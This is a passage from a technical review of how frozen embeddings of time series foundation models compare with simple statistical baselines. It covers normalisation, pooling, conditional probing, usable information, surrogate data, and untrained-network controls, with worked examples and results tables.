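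The removal step was not needed to reach this level. The study also reports a classifier that uses only log energy in the five bands, summarised over the electrodes in 30 numbers, and the same formula gives it an average of about 82%. The confirmed features did better than this classifier on sleep (0.74 to 0.75 against 0.66) but worse on the two seizure-related tasks. Overfitting is a likely reason, since one of those tasks had only 109 training windows for more than 200 columns of confirmed features.

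The fine-tuned models scored higher than the five-band classifier in all 15 combinations, by margins from 0.003 on depression to 0.239 on one of the seizure-related tasks. The remaining advantage could come from features outside the list of 63, from nonlinear combinations of the listed features, or from the pattern across electrodes, which the 30 summary numbers mostly omit.

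## Why a foundation model can match or lose to a few statistics

Band power beat every frozen encoder at recognising imagined movements, and two small feature sets beat all three time series models on strong synthetic shifts. These results have at least four possible explanations, and not all of them concern what a model learned.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
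| The label is close to a simple statistic | One or two features score near the maximum, so the embedding has no room to win | Try to change the statistic while the label stays true; for such a label, this is impossible |
| Input processing discarded the information | The features lose their lead when computed from the processed input | Refit the feature baseline after applying the model's own input processing |
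| The network has the information, but the pooling, layer or probe misses it | Another way of reading the same frozen weights raises the score | Change only the readout, and make the same change for an untrained copy |
| The label leaks through an unintended statistic | The features fail on data where that statistic no longer tracks the label | Break the link between the statistic and the label, then probe again |

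### Labels that are almost statistics

If a researcher labels a window "volatile" when its standard deviation exceeds 5, a baseline that includes the standard deviation can classify every window correctly. An embedding can then only match the baseline or do worse, whatever the model learned.

Few labels are this simple, but some come close, such as the trend class in the synthetic test by Choi and colleagues. Their larger baseline includes a regression slope, which measures trend.

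The embedding may score slightly below the baseline on such a label even if it encodes the standard deviation. The baseline has that statistic in a single column, while a probe on the embedding must learn from limited data how to combine several hundred numbers to approximate it. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink as the number of training windows grows.

A useful check is to compare only windows with nearly the same value of the statistic. If the label is a threshold on that statistic, almost all of these windows have the same label, which leaves nothing to classify. If both classes are still present, the embedding's score shows whether it separates them using anything besides the statistic. Mavani and colleagues used the same design with a label held fixed instead of a statistic when they probed for cadence among infrastructure gauges only.

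### Information lost before the first layer

Instance normalisation can make two different series identical. Take

x = (2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9) and 3x + 10 = (16, 22, 22, 22, 25, 25, 31, 37).

The first has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both become (−1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1, 2). In general, if x has mean m and standard deviation s, then ax + b with a > 0 has mean am + b and standard deviation as, so

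(ax + b − (am + b)) / (as) = (x − m) / s.

The network receives the same numbers for both series, so it computes the same embedding. A single threshold on the raw mean can separate the two series, but no choice of layer, pooling method or probe can, even if the layers after the normalisation are fine-tuned.

Goswami and colleagues generated sine waves, varied one property at a time and plotted MOMENT's embeddings in two dimensions. They found that MOMENT cannot separate vertically shifted series. They also report that it captures amplitude. By the same algebra, this cannot be true when one whole window is just a scaled copy of another, but it can be true when the amplitude changes relative to something else in the window, such as noise or a trend.

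In *Pre-trained Forecasting Models*, Auer, Klotz and colleagues (2025) repeated the shift test with 1,024 sine waves and two forecasting models, TiRex and Chronos Bolt (a faster variant of Chronos). The embeddings formed one cluster with no visible trace of the shift. When the researchers appended simple statistics of the raw series to each embedding, the points lined up in order of the shift. This was almost inevitable, because the statistics included each series' mean, which contains the shift directly.

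Forecasting models can discard level and scale because they restore them at the end by multiplying the predicted values by s and adding m, but a classifier has no such step. *Time Series as Language* (2026) points out that absolute scale is often informative in classification, so its tokenizer stores the two scale statistics as extra tokens.

Normalisation can discard more information when there are several channels. If a model normalises each axis of an accelerometer separately, all the axes end up with the same spread, and the embedding can't show which one varied most.

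Subsampling, like normalisation, loses information. MOMENT accepts 512 values and subsamples longer series. Keeping every fourth value of a 2,048-point series turns any cycle shorter than eight steps into a false, slower one. The faulty filters in Jeon and colleagues' EEG model had a similar effect on the rhythms that matter for imagined movement.

To test this explanation, a researcher can apply the model's preprocessing to each window before computing the features. If the baseline falls to the embedding's level, the information lost in preprocessing accounts for the gap. Jeon and colleagues computed band power from each model's preprocessed input, and band power still outperformed the models on motor imagery, so preprocessing cannot explain that result. This test does not detect information lost inside the model, such as through those faulty filters.

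### What normalisation costs, and what it gains

*Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (Feofanov, Tai and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. TS2Vec is a convolutional encoder from 2022, designed to be trained anew on every dataset. The researchers instead pretrained it once on synthetic series, in one version with raw input and another with instance-normalised input. They also trained two encoders that received both kinds of input. The table gives average accuracy in percent with a random forest, after pretraining on 100,000 series.

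| Input to the encoder | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw only | 77.43 | 72.02 |
| Normalised only | 80.35 | 70.56 |
| Both, trained directly | 80.52 | 73.41 |
| Both, trained to imitate the two single-input encoders | 81.08 | 73.90 |

Normalisation raised accuracy by 2.9 points on UCR and lowered it by 1.5 points on the multichannel UEA datasets. With two million pretraining series, it raised UCR accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered UEA accuracy by 2.0 points.

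The researchers attribute this pattern to shortcuts in training. TS2Vec is trained contrastively, to give matching parts of the same series similar vectors and different series different ones. With raw input, amplitude is an easy way to tell series apart, so the embedding mostly encodes amplitude. Normalisation removes that shortcut, so the network has to use shape instead. Amplitude is more useful on UEA, where one channel often deviates from the others, than on UCR, where most series are already normalised.

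This explanation is plausible, but accuracy on the archives tests it only indirectly. Probing both encoders for amplitude and shape in synthetic series would be a better test. If the explanation is right, discarding information may cause an embedding to lose to the raw mean on one label while improving its scores elsewhere.

The benefit of instance normalisation may be specific to training without labels. For networks trained directly for classification, *FIC-TSC* (2025) found that it did not help on most of the datasets tested. Normalisation can also bring the distributions of two classes closer together, for example when the classes differ mainly in level.

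### Putting the statistics back

Auer and colleagues tried to recover the lost information without retraining any model. They computed frozen embeddings for about 150 UCR and UEA datasets and trained a random forest on them, with two additions:

- **Patch statistics:** the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each of eight patches of the raw series, 32 numbers per channel in all.
- **A second embedding:** the same model's embedding of the differenced series, x(t) − x(t−1).

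With both additions, average accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for Chronos and from 0.79 to 0.80 for TiRex. The next table separates them.

| Model | Embedding alone | With differenced embedding | With patch statistics | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos (Base) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chronos Bolt (Base) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Toto | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| TiRex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

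Chronos gets the full improvement from the patch statistics alone, and Toto gets it from the differenced embedding alone. Neither addition changes TiRex's rounded average, but each improves its average rank across datasets.

The differenced embedding cannot restore level or scale. Differencing 3x + 10 removes the 10 and leaves three times the differences of x, and the model's normalisation then removes the factor of 3, so x and 3x + 10 still get the same embedding. Any gain from adding the differenced embedding must therefore come from patterns that were already in the normalised window but were hard to read from the original embedding.

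The patch statistics are more ambiguous because they restore the level and scale, but the eight patch means also outline the shape of the series, which survives normalisation. TiRex averaged 0.79 with a single patch, which gives only global statistics, and 0.80 with eight. The outline may thus matter as much as the lost scale. Computing the patch statistics after normalising the series could separate the two, because any remaining gain could not come from restoring level or scale.

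Mantis has similar statistics built into the network. As Feofanov and colleagues describe it in the MantisV2 paper, the model converts each series into 32 tokens from three sources:

1. A convolution summarises stretches of the normalised series.
2. Another convolution does the same for its first differences.
3. An encoder for single numbers receives the mean and standard deviation of each of 32 patches of the raw series.

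The model joins the three results for each patch and maps them to a token of 256 numbers. In the earlier example, the first source is the same for x and 3x + 10, but the third differs. With two patches, the means are 3.5 and 6.5 for x, and 20.5 and 29.5 for 3x + 10. The embeddings can therefore differ.

Each source improved accuracy on UCR. Replacing the differences with a second copy of the normalised-series branch gave worse results, so the benefit of differencing did not come merely from extra parameters.

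In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers appended embeddings of the differenced series, much as Auer and colleagues had done. Accuracy rose by another 0.29 points for MantisV2 and 0.67 for the related Mantis+, even though both models already received the differences as input. An improvement from adding a feature therefore does not prove that the model lacked the information.

### Information that the probe does not reach

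The choice of readout can matter more than any added statistic. For TiRex, Auer and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the same hidden states to one vector:

| Positions in the series | Layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last only | Last only | 0.70 |
| Average of all | Last only | 0.75 |
| Average of all | All, joined end to end | 0.79 |

They also tested a simple nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping, which stretches series in time to align them before comparing them. It scored 0.73. With the same weights, TiRex scores below this baseline with one readout and above it with another. Joining all the layers also gives the classifier many more numbers, so some of the last improvement may come from the larger input.

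The best layer depends on what the model was trained to do. Feofanov and colleagues found that the early layers of TiRex and Chronos-2 are the most useful for classification, and suggest that the final layers specialise in forecasting. In their own model, adding the average of the other tokens to the summary token raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. TiRex scored slightly above the original Mantis with a random forest (0.79 against 0.78) but below it with a nearest-neighbour classifier (0.74 against 0.76). Auer and colleagues suggest that both embeddings contain the relevant information, but that Mantis arranges it so that simple classifiers can use it.

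Pooling can remove a property altogether, as the number of parallel series in telemetry shows. If a window holds V series with embeddings h₁, …, h_V, averaging over the series gives

(h₁ + … + h_V) / V.

A window with one series whose embedding is (2, 4) gives (2, 4), and so does a window with three such series. A sum would give (2, 4) for the first window and (6, 12) for the second, so the result would still reflect the number of series.

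Some traces of the count may survive averaging. An average over many different series varies less between windows, but a linear probe can make little use of that change in spread. Toto also mixes information between parallel series before pooling. This may be why its embedding scored above the shuffled-label floor on the count, while MOMENT, which processes each series separately, did no better than its untrained copy.

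Mavani and colleagues list averaging as only one possible cause, because Toto's architecture, input format and type of classifier also differed from those of the models that did better. Replacing the average with a sum and changing nothing else would test whether averaging is a cause.

Averaging over channels also lowers accuracy in ordinary classification. On the multichannel datasets, TiRex scored 0.74 when Auer and colleagues joined the channel embeddings end to end and 0.67 when they averaged them. Joining did better for every model they tested. But joining is harder to use on telemetry, where the number of series varies from window to window, so the vectors would have different lengths. Padding them to a common length would reveal how many series there were.

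Jeon and colleagues tested a more flexible readout for two EEG models on three datasets. They replaced mean pooling with a trainable attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each token, and the score fell in all six cases, by 0.007 to 0.069. Nonlinear probes rarely helped either, so the readout is probably not the main reason for those models' low scores. However, the attention layer had more parameters to learn from the same labels and may have overfitted.

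Fine-tuning is a poor test of this explanation because it changes the weights. CBraMod improved greatly on motor imagery after fine-tuning, but its pretrained weights may have discarded the signal in an early layer, and fine-tuning may have changed them to preserve it. A test of the readout must keep the weights fixed. It should also include an untrained copy of the network, since a strong readout can learn the task itself.

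### Labels that leak

A statistic can predict a label without being part of what the label means. In GunPointOldVersusYoung, the mean hand position is a leak of this kind. It separated younger from older actors perfectly, but moving the camera would change the mean without changing anyone's age. The "volatile" label, in contrast, is close to a statistic, because changing the standard deviation enough changes the label.

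If a series' level or spread leaks the label, instance normalisation removes that clue from the model's input, so losing to the simple statistics is not evidence that the embedding represents the intended property badly. A tie is more likely when the leak is in a statistic that normalisation preserves, such as autocorrelation, because both probes can use it.

With synthetic data, a researcher can fix this by varying the unintended statistic independently of the label. Choi and colleagues did this by drawing persistence from the same distribution in all four classes, though their separate test of persistence still leaked information through the variance. With real data, a researcher can match the classes on the suspected statistic or test on recordings from other equipment. New equipment usually changes several things at once, so matching gives a clearer answer when there are enough windows.

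### Several causes at once

Several of these explanations can apply at once, as they do for the strong synthetic shifts. There, the larger baseline contains features close to the labels, the models never receive the raw spread, and the fixed noise level makes that spread unusually informative. The linear probes may also miss information in the embeddings.

Refitting the baselines to standardised windows would help separate these causes, because trending and stationary windows would no longer differ in spread. The order-free baseline could still use excess kurtosis, but by a rough calculation a mid-range trend changes that by only about 1.4 standard errors. The same trend would raise lag-1 autocorrelation, which the larger baseline includes, from about 0.6 to 0.9, or roughly four standard errors.

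The order-free baseline should lose much of its ability to tell trends from stationary windows, and the larger baseline should lose less. If both kept their original scores, the missing spread could not explain why the models did worse.

### What follows from a tie

A tie does not show that the model lacks the property. In the extreme case, the embedding and the features both predict a label perfectly, so neither can improve.

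A tie also does not show that the model computes only those statistics. Two probes that each classify 80 of 100 windows correctly may be right about the same 80 windows, or may share as few as 60 correct answers. An overlap of only 60 would suggest that the probes use different information, despite their equal scores.

If a probe on the embedding only ties with the baseline, its score is not evidence that the embedding contains anything beyond the baseline statistics. A probe on an embedding that contained only linear combinations of those statistics would be expected to score about the same. This is true even if the tied score is well above chance, such as 0.90.

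Other evidence can still support a stronger claim. For example, Wiliński and colleagues made MOMENT's flat output periodic by changing its hidden states.

A loss alone shows only that this probe, on this embedding, recovered less than the features did. Any further conclusion depends on the cause. If normalisation removed the level, the embedding provably cannot contain it, but if averaging removed the count, the network's other hidden states may still contain it.

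### Is a tailored baseline unfair?

One objection is that the researcher knows the labels when choosing the features. For example, someone who plans to classify trends will include a slope. The embedding comes from a model trained without knowledge of the task, and it is valuable because it serves many tasks at once. Choi and colleagues rely on this argument when they propose monitoring several kinds of fault with one embedding.

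This is a good reason to use an embedding, but it does not make the probe score better evidence. If a slope predicts the label as well as the embedding does, the score has a simple explanation, regardless of who thought of the slope or why. Picking baseline features by their test scores is still as unfair as picking layers that way. The features must also be simple, because matching an elaborate change detector would be an achievement for the embedding.

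The argument that a foundation model can serve many tasks is about convenience, and one label is not enough to test it. The right baseline is a set of features fixed in advance and used on every task. The model and the baseline then both need a new probe for each task, but neither needs new features.

Catch22+ is close to such a baseline. With the better classifier for each representation, it practically tied with MOMENT on UCR and lost to MantisV2. Feofanov and colleagues also report both classifiers on UEA, where the same comparison gives 69.6% for Catch22+, 71.7% for MOMENT, 72.4% for Chronos-2, 72.5% for TiRex and 75.5% for MantisV2. These results support the claim of convenience, especially for models built for classification, though MOMENT's advantage is small.

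A general encoder can beat specialised ones. The same researchers compared TS2Vec-FM, their single encoder pretrained on synthetic series, with TS2Vec encoders they trained separately on each of the 155 datasets. With logistic regression, TS2Vec-FM scored 83.3% on UCR and 75.3% on UEA, while the specialised encoders scored 81.4% and 70.8%. TS2Vec-FM also had a larger output and received both raw and normalised input, so pretraining on varied data may not explain the whole difference.

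These archives test general usefulness on real classification problems. To support the claim about monitoring, a study would need to fix one embedding and one feature set in advance and compare them on many kinds of change, including some that nobody had in mind when choosing the features.

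## Measuring what the embedding adds beyond the features

Mavani and colleagues summarise each comparison by subtracting the baseline's macro-F1 from the embedding's. This difference, the baselined gain, shows which of the two predicts a label better. It doesn't show whether the embedding contains anything that the features lack, since two probes with equal scores may classify different windows correctly. To find out, a researcher can give one probe both the embedding and the features, or build a task that a probe cannot solve from the features alone.

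### Two bits and two kinds of gain

Suppose windows fall into four equally likely classes: low and rising, low and falling, high and rising, and high and falling. Identifying the class takes two bits, one for the level and one for the direction. The only feature is the mean, which reveals the level. The embedding reveals only the direction, because the model normalises its input.

Each probe removes one bit of uncertainty and picks the right class half the time, so the baselined gain is 0. A probe that receives both inputs classifies every window correctly. The conditional gain, the score with both inputs minus the score with the features alone, is therefore 1 bit, or 50 percentage points of accuracy.

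Now suppose the embedding reveals the level instead. Both probes still score the same, but joining them adds nothing.

| | Bits left, features | Bits left, embedding | Bits left, both | Baselined gain | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding reveals the other bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Embedding reveals the same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The baselined gain can be negative even when the embedding adds information. If eight classes are encoded as three bits, and the features determine two of the bits while the embedding determines only the third, the baselined gain is −1 bit and the conditional gain is +1 bit.

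### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) turned this comparison into a method for language models. The method trains one probe on the features and embedding joined end to end, [features; embedding], and another on [features; zeros], then subtracts the second score from the first. The zeros only keep the input the same length and have no effect on a linear probe's output, so training a linear probe on the features alone would also work.

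Their motivating example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation alone would predict part of speech much less accurately than a baseline that uses only the word. The conditional gain would still be positive, because the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

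The conditional gain can be negative when labels are few, although with unlimited data the joint probe could avoid any loss by giving the embedding zero weight. Adding catch22 to the mean and standard deviation lowered accuracy on the schizophrenia scans, and adding 768 embedding dimensions to twenty features could do the same.

A single penalty on all the weights makes this more likely, since a penalty strong enough for the embedding also shrinks the weights on the features. One remedy is to multiply the standardised features by a constant chosen on validation data. Multiplying by 10 lets their weights be a tenth as large, which makes the squared penalty on them 100 times smaller.

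### Why ordinary mutual information cannot serve

Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about a label for an ideal observer, who can do any computation. If no two windows share an embedding, this observer can recover the window from its embedding, so the embedding is exactly as informative as the window. A trained network, an untrained one and a table that gives each window a serial number would then all get the same value, with or without conditioning on the features.

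Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. To the ideal observer it is as informative as the plain text, but to anyone without the key it is nearly useless. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](y) that any f in V can reach.

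Here f[r](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true label y after receiving the input r. The usable information, or V-information, in R about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R), where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a predictor without any input. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs, so that the conditional gain estimates

H_V(Y | features) − H_V(Y | features, embedding).

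The signed slope b from the earlier trend example shows the difference. The ideal observer gets 1 bit from b about whether a window has a trend. Logistic regression gets 0 bits, because up and down are equally common and the best weight on b is therefore zero. From |b| it gets the full bit. Taking the absolute value has created usable information, although it created none in the ordinary sense. (Bits and accuracy can disagree, since a linear rule on b still reached 75% accuracy in that example.)

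The gain is in bits only if the score is the average log probability on test data. For linear regression with fixed normal errors, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R² times the variance of the label, so a gain in R² has a similar interpretation. A gain in macro-F1 does not, but it can still be a useful comparison.

Other researchers have since adopted the conditional version. *RORA* (2024) applies it to written explanations of a model's answers, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations.

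### What conditioning changed for ELMo

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, an older language model with one layer of word vectors that ignore context and two layers above it that use context. They used the word vectors as the baseline. The table gives both gains in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
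| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the baselined gain falls by 0.04 bits between the layers and the conditional gain by only 0.02. The definitions explain why. Subtracting the baselined gain from the conditional gain leaves

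H_V(Y | embedding) − H_V(Y | features, embedding),

which is what the features add to the embedding. This is 0.02 bits for the first layer and 0.04 for the second. The second layer has therefore lost more of what the word vectors already provided, while it has kept most of what the model worked out from context. In RoBERTa, a newer model with twelve such layers, information about part of speech that the word vectors lack also lasted into deeper layers than the baselined gain suggested.

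By the same formula, the conditional gain should never be smaller than the baselined gain, but for sentiment in the first layer the conditional gain is 0.17 bits and the baselined gain is 0.18. This must be due to rounding or estimation error, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table mean little.

### Joint probes on time series

Some researchers already combine embeddings with features to improve accuracy. *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) joins a frozen MOMENT embedding of 1,024 numbers with statistics on time, frequency and correlation. The improvement Auer and colleagues got from adding patch statistics to Chronos measures what the statistics add to the embedding. Measuring what Chronos adds to the statistics would mean subtracting the accuracy of the patch statistics alone from the joint accuracy.

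*When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) applies conditional usable information to forecasting with written annotations. The recent values of the series serve as the features, and an embedding of the text replaces the model's embedding. The paper measures the increase in R² from adding the text embedding to a ridge regression on the recent values.

On a synthetic sine wave interrupted by flat stretches, correct annotations produced the largest gain. Incorrect annotations still produced a larger gain than irrelevant ones, because they gave the opposite direction at 70% of the points and a regression could reverse them. A conditional gain is therefore evidence that a representation has predictive value, even when the representation is systematically wrong.

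They also tried several other estimators of conditional information, and warn that the difference between two separately biased estimates can contain an error larger than the gain. They advise repeating the measurement with mismatched pairs. For a probe on time series, this means joining each window's features to the embedding of another window chosen at random. Suppose the features alone score 0.70, the mismatched pairs 0.66 and the correct pairs 0.70. The conditional gain is 0, but the correct pairs score 0.04 higher than the mismatched ones, which suggests that the embedding does add information and that fitting hundreds of extra weights lowered the score enough to hide it.

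A narrower mismatch can be even more informative. On seven real datasets, text usually added information, but in most cases text from the wrong date in the same domain did about as well, so the text was informative about the topic but not the date. With telemetry, a researcher could swap embeddings between windows from the same server. If the gain survives, the embedding helps by identifying the server and may add nothing about the individual window.

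### Tasks that the features cannot solve

The other approach is to change the data so that chosen features become useless. The mildest way is to z-score every window, which Henderson and colleagues also proposed, along with reporting gains over simple statistics. Another way is to draw nuisance parameters such as level, noise and the time of a change from the same distribution in every class, as Choi and colleagues did with persistence. This removes shortcuts but does not disable any feature completely. For example, a mean shift still widens a window's spread when the noise level is random, though the spread becomes weaker evidence.

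A stricter test uses surrogate series, which are randomised copies of a window that keep some of its properties exactly or nearly and scramble the rest. The probe must distinguish originals from surrogates, so any feature that the surrogates preserve doesn't help.

Shuffling the time points produces the simplest surrogate. Every order-free statistic stays the same, but lag-1 autocorrelation usually solves the task at once. To disable autocorrelation as well, a researcher can randomise the Fourier phases. The Fourier transform writes a window of N values as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude |S(k)| and a phase. The surrogate keeps the amplitudes and draws new phases α(k):

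x̃(t) = (1/√N) Σ |S(k)| · e^(iα(k)) · e^(−2πikt/N)

The phases of frequencies k and N − k must be opposite in sign so that the values are real, and the k = 0 term stays unchanged to preserve the mean. Band power depends only on the amplitudes, so it is identical in both classes, and the autocorrelations are nearly identical.

Randomizing the phases does change the distribution of values. For example, a 128-point window with a single 1 and 127 zeros has equal amplitudes at all nonzero frequencies, as white noise does on average. Randomizing its phases turns it into noise and lowers its excess kurtosis from 123 to around 0, so kurtosis alone would be enough to solve the task.

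| Change to the data | Features it blinds | Features that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score every window | Mean, standard deviation, total power | Quantiles, kurtosis, autocorrelation |
| Randomise nuisance parameters equally | None completely | Features that respond to the class itself |
| Shuffle time points | All order-free statistics | Autocorrelation, differences, patch means |
| Randomise Fourier phases | Mean, standard deviation, band power; autocorrelation nearly | Quantiles, kurtosis, patch statistics |
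| Iterative method | All order-free statistics; band power and autocorrelation nearly | Patch statistics, cubed differences |

### The iterative method, step by step

Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, found a way to keep both the values and, very nearly, the spectrum:

1. Store the window's values in sorted order, and store the amplitudes of its Fourier transform.
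2. Shuffle the values at random.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases and transform back. The spectrum is now right, but the values have changed.
4. Replace the smallest value with the smallest stored value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The values are now right, but the spectrum is slightly off.
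5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order of the values stops changing or the spectrum is close enough.

The transform of a four-value window consists of the sum, one wave and an alternating term. For the window (2, 3, 11, 8), the sum is 24. The wave has two parts, x(1) − x(3) = −9 and x(2) − x(4) = −5, so its amplitude is √(81 + 25) = 10.30. The alternating term is 2 − 3 + 11 − 8 = 2.

Suppose the shuffle gives (2, 11, 3, 8). Its wave has parts −1 and 3, with an amplitude of 3.16, and its alternating term is −14. Step 3 scales the wave's parts to −3.26 and 9.77 and shrinks the alternating term to −2. Transforming back gives (3.87, 11.38, 7.13, 1.62). Step 4 replaces each number with the original value of the same rank, which gives (3, 11, 8, 2).

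This result has exactly the right values and amplitudes only because it is the original window started one step later. Schreiber and Schmitz call such a cyclic shift a trivial solution and note that one cannot otherwise expect to match both exactly. In longer windows, the procedure stops when the correction in step 3 is too small to change the order of the values, which leaves a small error in the spectrum. In their test on a distorted AR(1) process, that error shrank in proportion to 1/√N, so short windows had the least accurate surrogates.

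An older method adjusts the values and randomises the phases only once, which tends to flatten the spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz compared it with the iterative method on strongly correlated series that were linear apart from a distortion in measurement. A nonlinearity test that should have given false positives in 5% of trials gave them in 66% with the older surrogates. The iterative method reached the correct rate after about seven rounds. In a probing study, a flattened spectrum would let band power separate originals from surrogates.

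### Clues that surrogates leave behind

The Fourier transform treats a window as if it repeated forever, so a difference between the first and last values counts as a jump. Randomising the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate. Schreiber and Schmitz show in *Surrogate time series* that this can make a smooth series visibly rougher even when the jump accounts for only 0.45% of its total power.

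Windows with trends or mean shifts are especially vulnerable. In the earlier window (2, 4, 3, 5, 9, 11, 10, 12), the seven squared steps add up to 34, and the squared jump from 12 back to 2 is 100. Phase randomisation preserves the total of 134 but, on average, spreads it evenly over all eight steps, so the seven that a feature can measure add up to about 117 instead of 34. The surrogate would be easy to tell from the original by the spread of its first differences. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend choosing a stretch whose ends match, but a window with a strong trend may not contain a long stretch like that.

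Surrogates also even out changes in power over time. If the original is quiet in its first half and noisy in its second, the surrogate is usually about equally noisy throughout, so the two can be told apart by their patch standard deviations. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) accounts for both this problem and the remaining spectral error. The study trains a linear probe to separate EEG embeddings of originals from those of iterative surrogates, and runs the same task on spectral power as a baseline. With multichannel data, it also applies the same random phases to every channel, which roughly preserves the phase differences between channels.

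The rank step in the iterative method may create relations between phases that a probe could learn to recognise. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a forecasting study, therefore repeats its analysis with plain phase-randomised surrogates, which lack the rank step. Agreement between the two sets of results makes such an artefact a less likely explanation.

*Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) adds a third type, which cuts a recording into blocks and shuffles them. Short-range patterns survive within each block, so features such as lag-1 autocorrelation hardly change, and a probe must rely on longer patterns or on the breaks between blocks. The study runs the iterative method for five rounds, fewer than the seven that Schreiber and Schmitz needed in their difficult example. Five may be enough for its recordings,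 but the remaining spectral error is worth checking.

Researchers can also use surrogates as test inputs for the original task. In *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026), randomising the phases lowered every tested EEG foundation model's score on all four benchmarks. The paper plausibly concludes that the models use phase-dependent structure, but phase randomisation also changes the distribution of values and removes bursts of power. These changes would make kurtosis and patch standard deviations less informative too, so the drop in scores doesn't show that the models detect anything more complex than these statistics.

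### What a gain leaves open

A conditional gain depends on which features the baseline includes. If an embedding adds 0.1 to the score of a baseline that lacks half-window means, adding those means to the baseline might remove the gain.

The embedding can also help without containing any information about the label. Suppose the feature is a sensor reading equal to y + n, where y is the label and n is an unrelated offset, and the embedding contains only n. A probe on the embedding alone can do no better than chance, but a joint probe can subtract n from the reading and recover y exactly. The conditional gain is then large because the embedding corrects the feature, so it is best to report the embedding's own score alongside the gain. Even a gain that reflects the label does not show that the model uses the property, as the donor exchange in Toto illustrated.

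A gain also does not show that pretraining was responsible. Many networks contain units that compute max(0, w·b + c) for some input b. If c = 0 and two units have random weights, one positive and one negative, a linear probe can combine them to get |b|, since max(0, b) + max(0, −b) = |b|. In the slope example, this untrained layer adds a full bit of usable information to the signed slope.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general version of this argument. Suppose a property z of the input x is an average of random features ψ, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

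z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ(x; ω)],

where ω stands for the random parameters of one feature. Draw d features independently and average their weighted values. This average is a linear readout, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is a bound on the size of the features and R measures how complicated z is. Doubling the number of features halves the bound. A rich enough random network therefore allows an accurate linear readout of any property of this kind, although a probe with a few hundred labels may not find it.

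In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, an untrained network needed only about 100 units before a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. At that width, the probe score no longer distinguished the untrained network from a trained one.

### The same test on vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues probed pretrained image models and their untrained copies. Their SVG-World dataset contains drawings of four people and two animals, and the probe must recover twelve position coordinates. Three other datasets show simpler objects with known properties such as size, position and angle, and CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives the average R² for DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer with an embedding of 768 numbers, and for linear probes on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

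| Dataset | Pretrained | Untrained copy | Shrunken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.496 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.636 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.07 | not run |

Pretraining clearly helped on four of the five datasets, so random features do not fully explain the results at this size. On 3D Shapes, the untrained copy did as well as the pretrained model. On SVG-World, an untrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored slightly above the pretrained one (0.95 against 0.93).

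The last column leads to a different conclusion from the comparison with untrained copies. The shrunken image beats the pretrained model on three of the four datasets where both have scores, including SVG-World, where pretraining added 0.25. The image has more numbers than the embedding (3,072 against 768), but a linear probe on it needs no network. A pretrained model can therefore beat its untrained copy without beating the raw input, and the results show it beating both only on MPI3D.

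The gap also depended on how the penalty was set. With the same fixed penalty, the trained network scored 0.88 on SVG-World and its untrained copy scored 0.33, a gap of 0.55. Tuning the penalty for each network reduced the gap to 0.25, mostly by raising the untrained copy's score. A fixed penalty lowers the untrained copy's score more because its features vary much less.

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest adding tests of how prominent a property is in the embedding. One test, reverse predictivity, fits a linear regression from the known properties to the embedding and measures the share of the embedding's variance that the properties explain. Suppose an embedding has 768 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and two of them are the properties of interest. A probe recovers both properties perfectly, but they explain only 2/768, or about 0.3%, of the variance.

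On SVG-World, the positions explained 19% of the variance in the pretrained embedding and 2% in the untrained one. When a probe was trained on one drawing style and tested on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true positions for the pretrained network and 0.23 for the untrained copy. Both of these correlations used averages over image patches.

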